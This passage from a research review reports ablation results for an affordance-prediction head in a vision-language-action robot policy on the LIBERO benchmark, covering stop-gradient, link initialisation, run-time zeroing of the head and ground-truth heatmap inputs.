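| no head | 90.6% | 85.2% | 93.1% |
| head, no stop-gradient | 62.0% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| mixed in, link starts at zero | 94.8% | 82.6% | 93.8% |
| added, link starts at zero | 93.4% | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| mixed in, link starts at random | 96.0% | 89.4% | 95.8% |
| added, link starts at random | 96.2% | 91.4% | 96.2% |

Without the stop-gradient, the policy was worse than with no head, and it lost nearly 29 points on the tasks that depend on the instruction. An and colleagues think the head's training errors had weakened the backbone's language understanding. With the stop-gradient, the starting strength of the link mattered most. A link that started at zero stayed close to zero, because the action network could already extract the same information from the visual features and gained little from the head.

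The best version slightly exceeds AffordanceVLA's 95.8% and has less than 1% more parameters than the plain policy. Each version had 2,000 test trials, so the gain from 93.1% to 96.2% is too large to be due to chance in testing. But An and colleagues trained each version only once, on one simulated benchmark, and a second training run might change the figures.

They then tested whether the finished policy uses the head by replacing the head's features with zeros while the robot was running. In a version whose link had started at zero, success on the Goal tasks barely changed, going from 94.8% to 95.6%. The head had improved the policy during training but contributed nothing afterward. In a preliminary version whose link had started at random values, the same change lowered success on the Goal tasks by 28 percentage points. That policy had come to depend on the head, although a policy trained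 without one succeeds at 90.6% of those tasks.

In another preliminary experiment, An and colleagues gave the policy the correct heatmap as an extra image in both training and testing, which should have been the best possible affordance model. Average success fell from 94.0% to about 88%, and success on the multi-stage tasks fell by 19 points. They believe the policy took a shortcut, following the map and paying less attention to the instruction. Kong and colleagues saw much the same with their masks on a real robot, so the evidence doesn't come from one simulator alone.

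The head was still useful for diagnosis. Its predicted contact points were within a few pixels of the true ones on images it had not trained on. When the robot failed at multi-stage tasks, it had usually chosen the right target but then placed an object badly, for example on an occupied burner. A person could tell from the heatmap that the movement was at fault, which would be harder to see in a policy without a head.

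These results consistently show that a vision-language-action model can gain from affordance labels during training, but give little reason to think it needs an affordance module when it runs. However, the policies already succeeded at over 90% of the ordinary LIBERO tasks, so an extra input could add little. In A²-VLA, affordances at run time did help π0.5 with unfamiliar tools. Those affordances came from sources outside the policy, namely a larger model's knowledge of tools and simulated trials. An affordance model is probably worth running alongside a capable policy when it uses evidence that the policy doesn't have.
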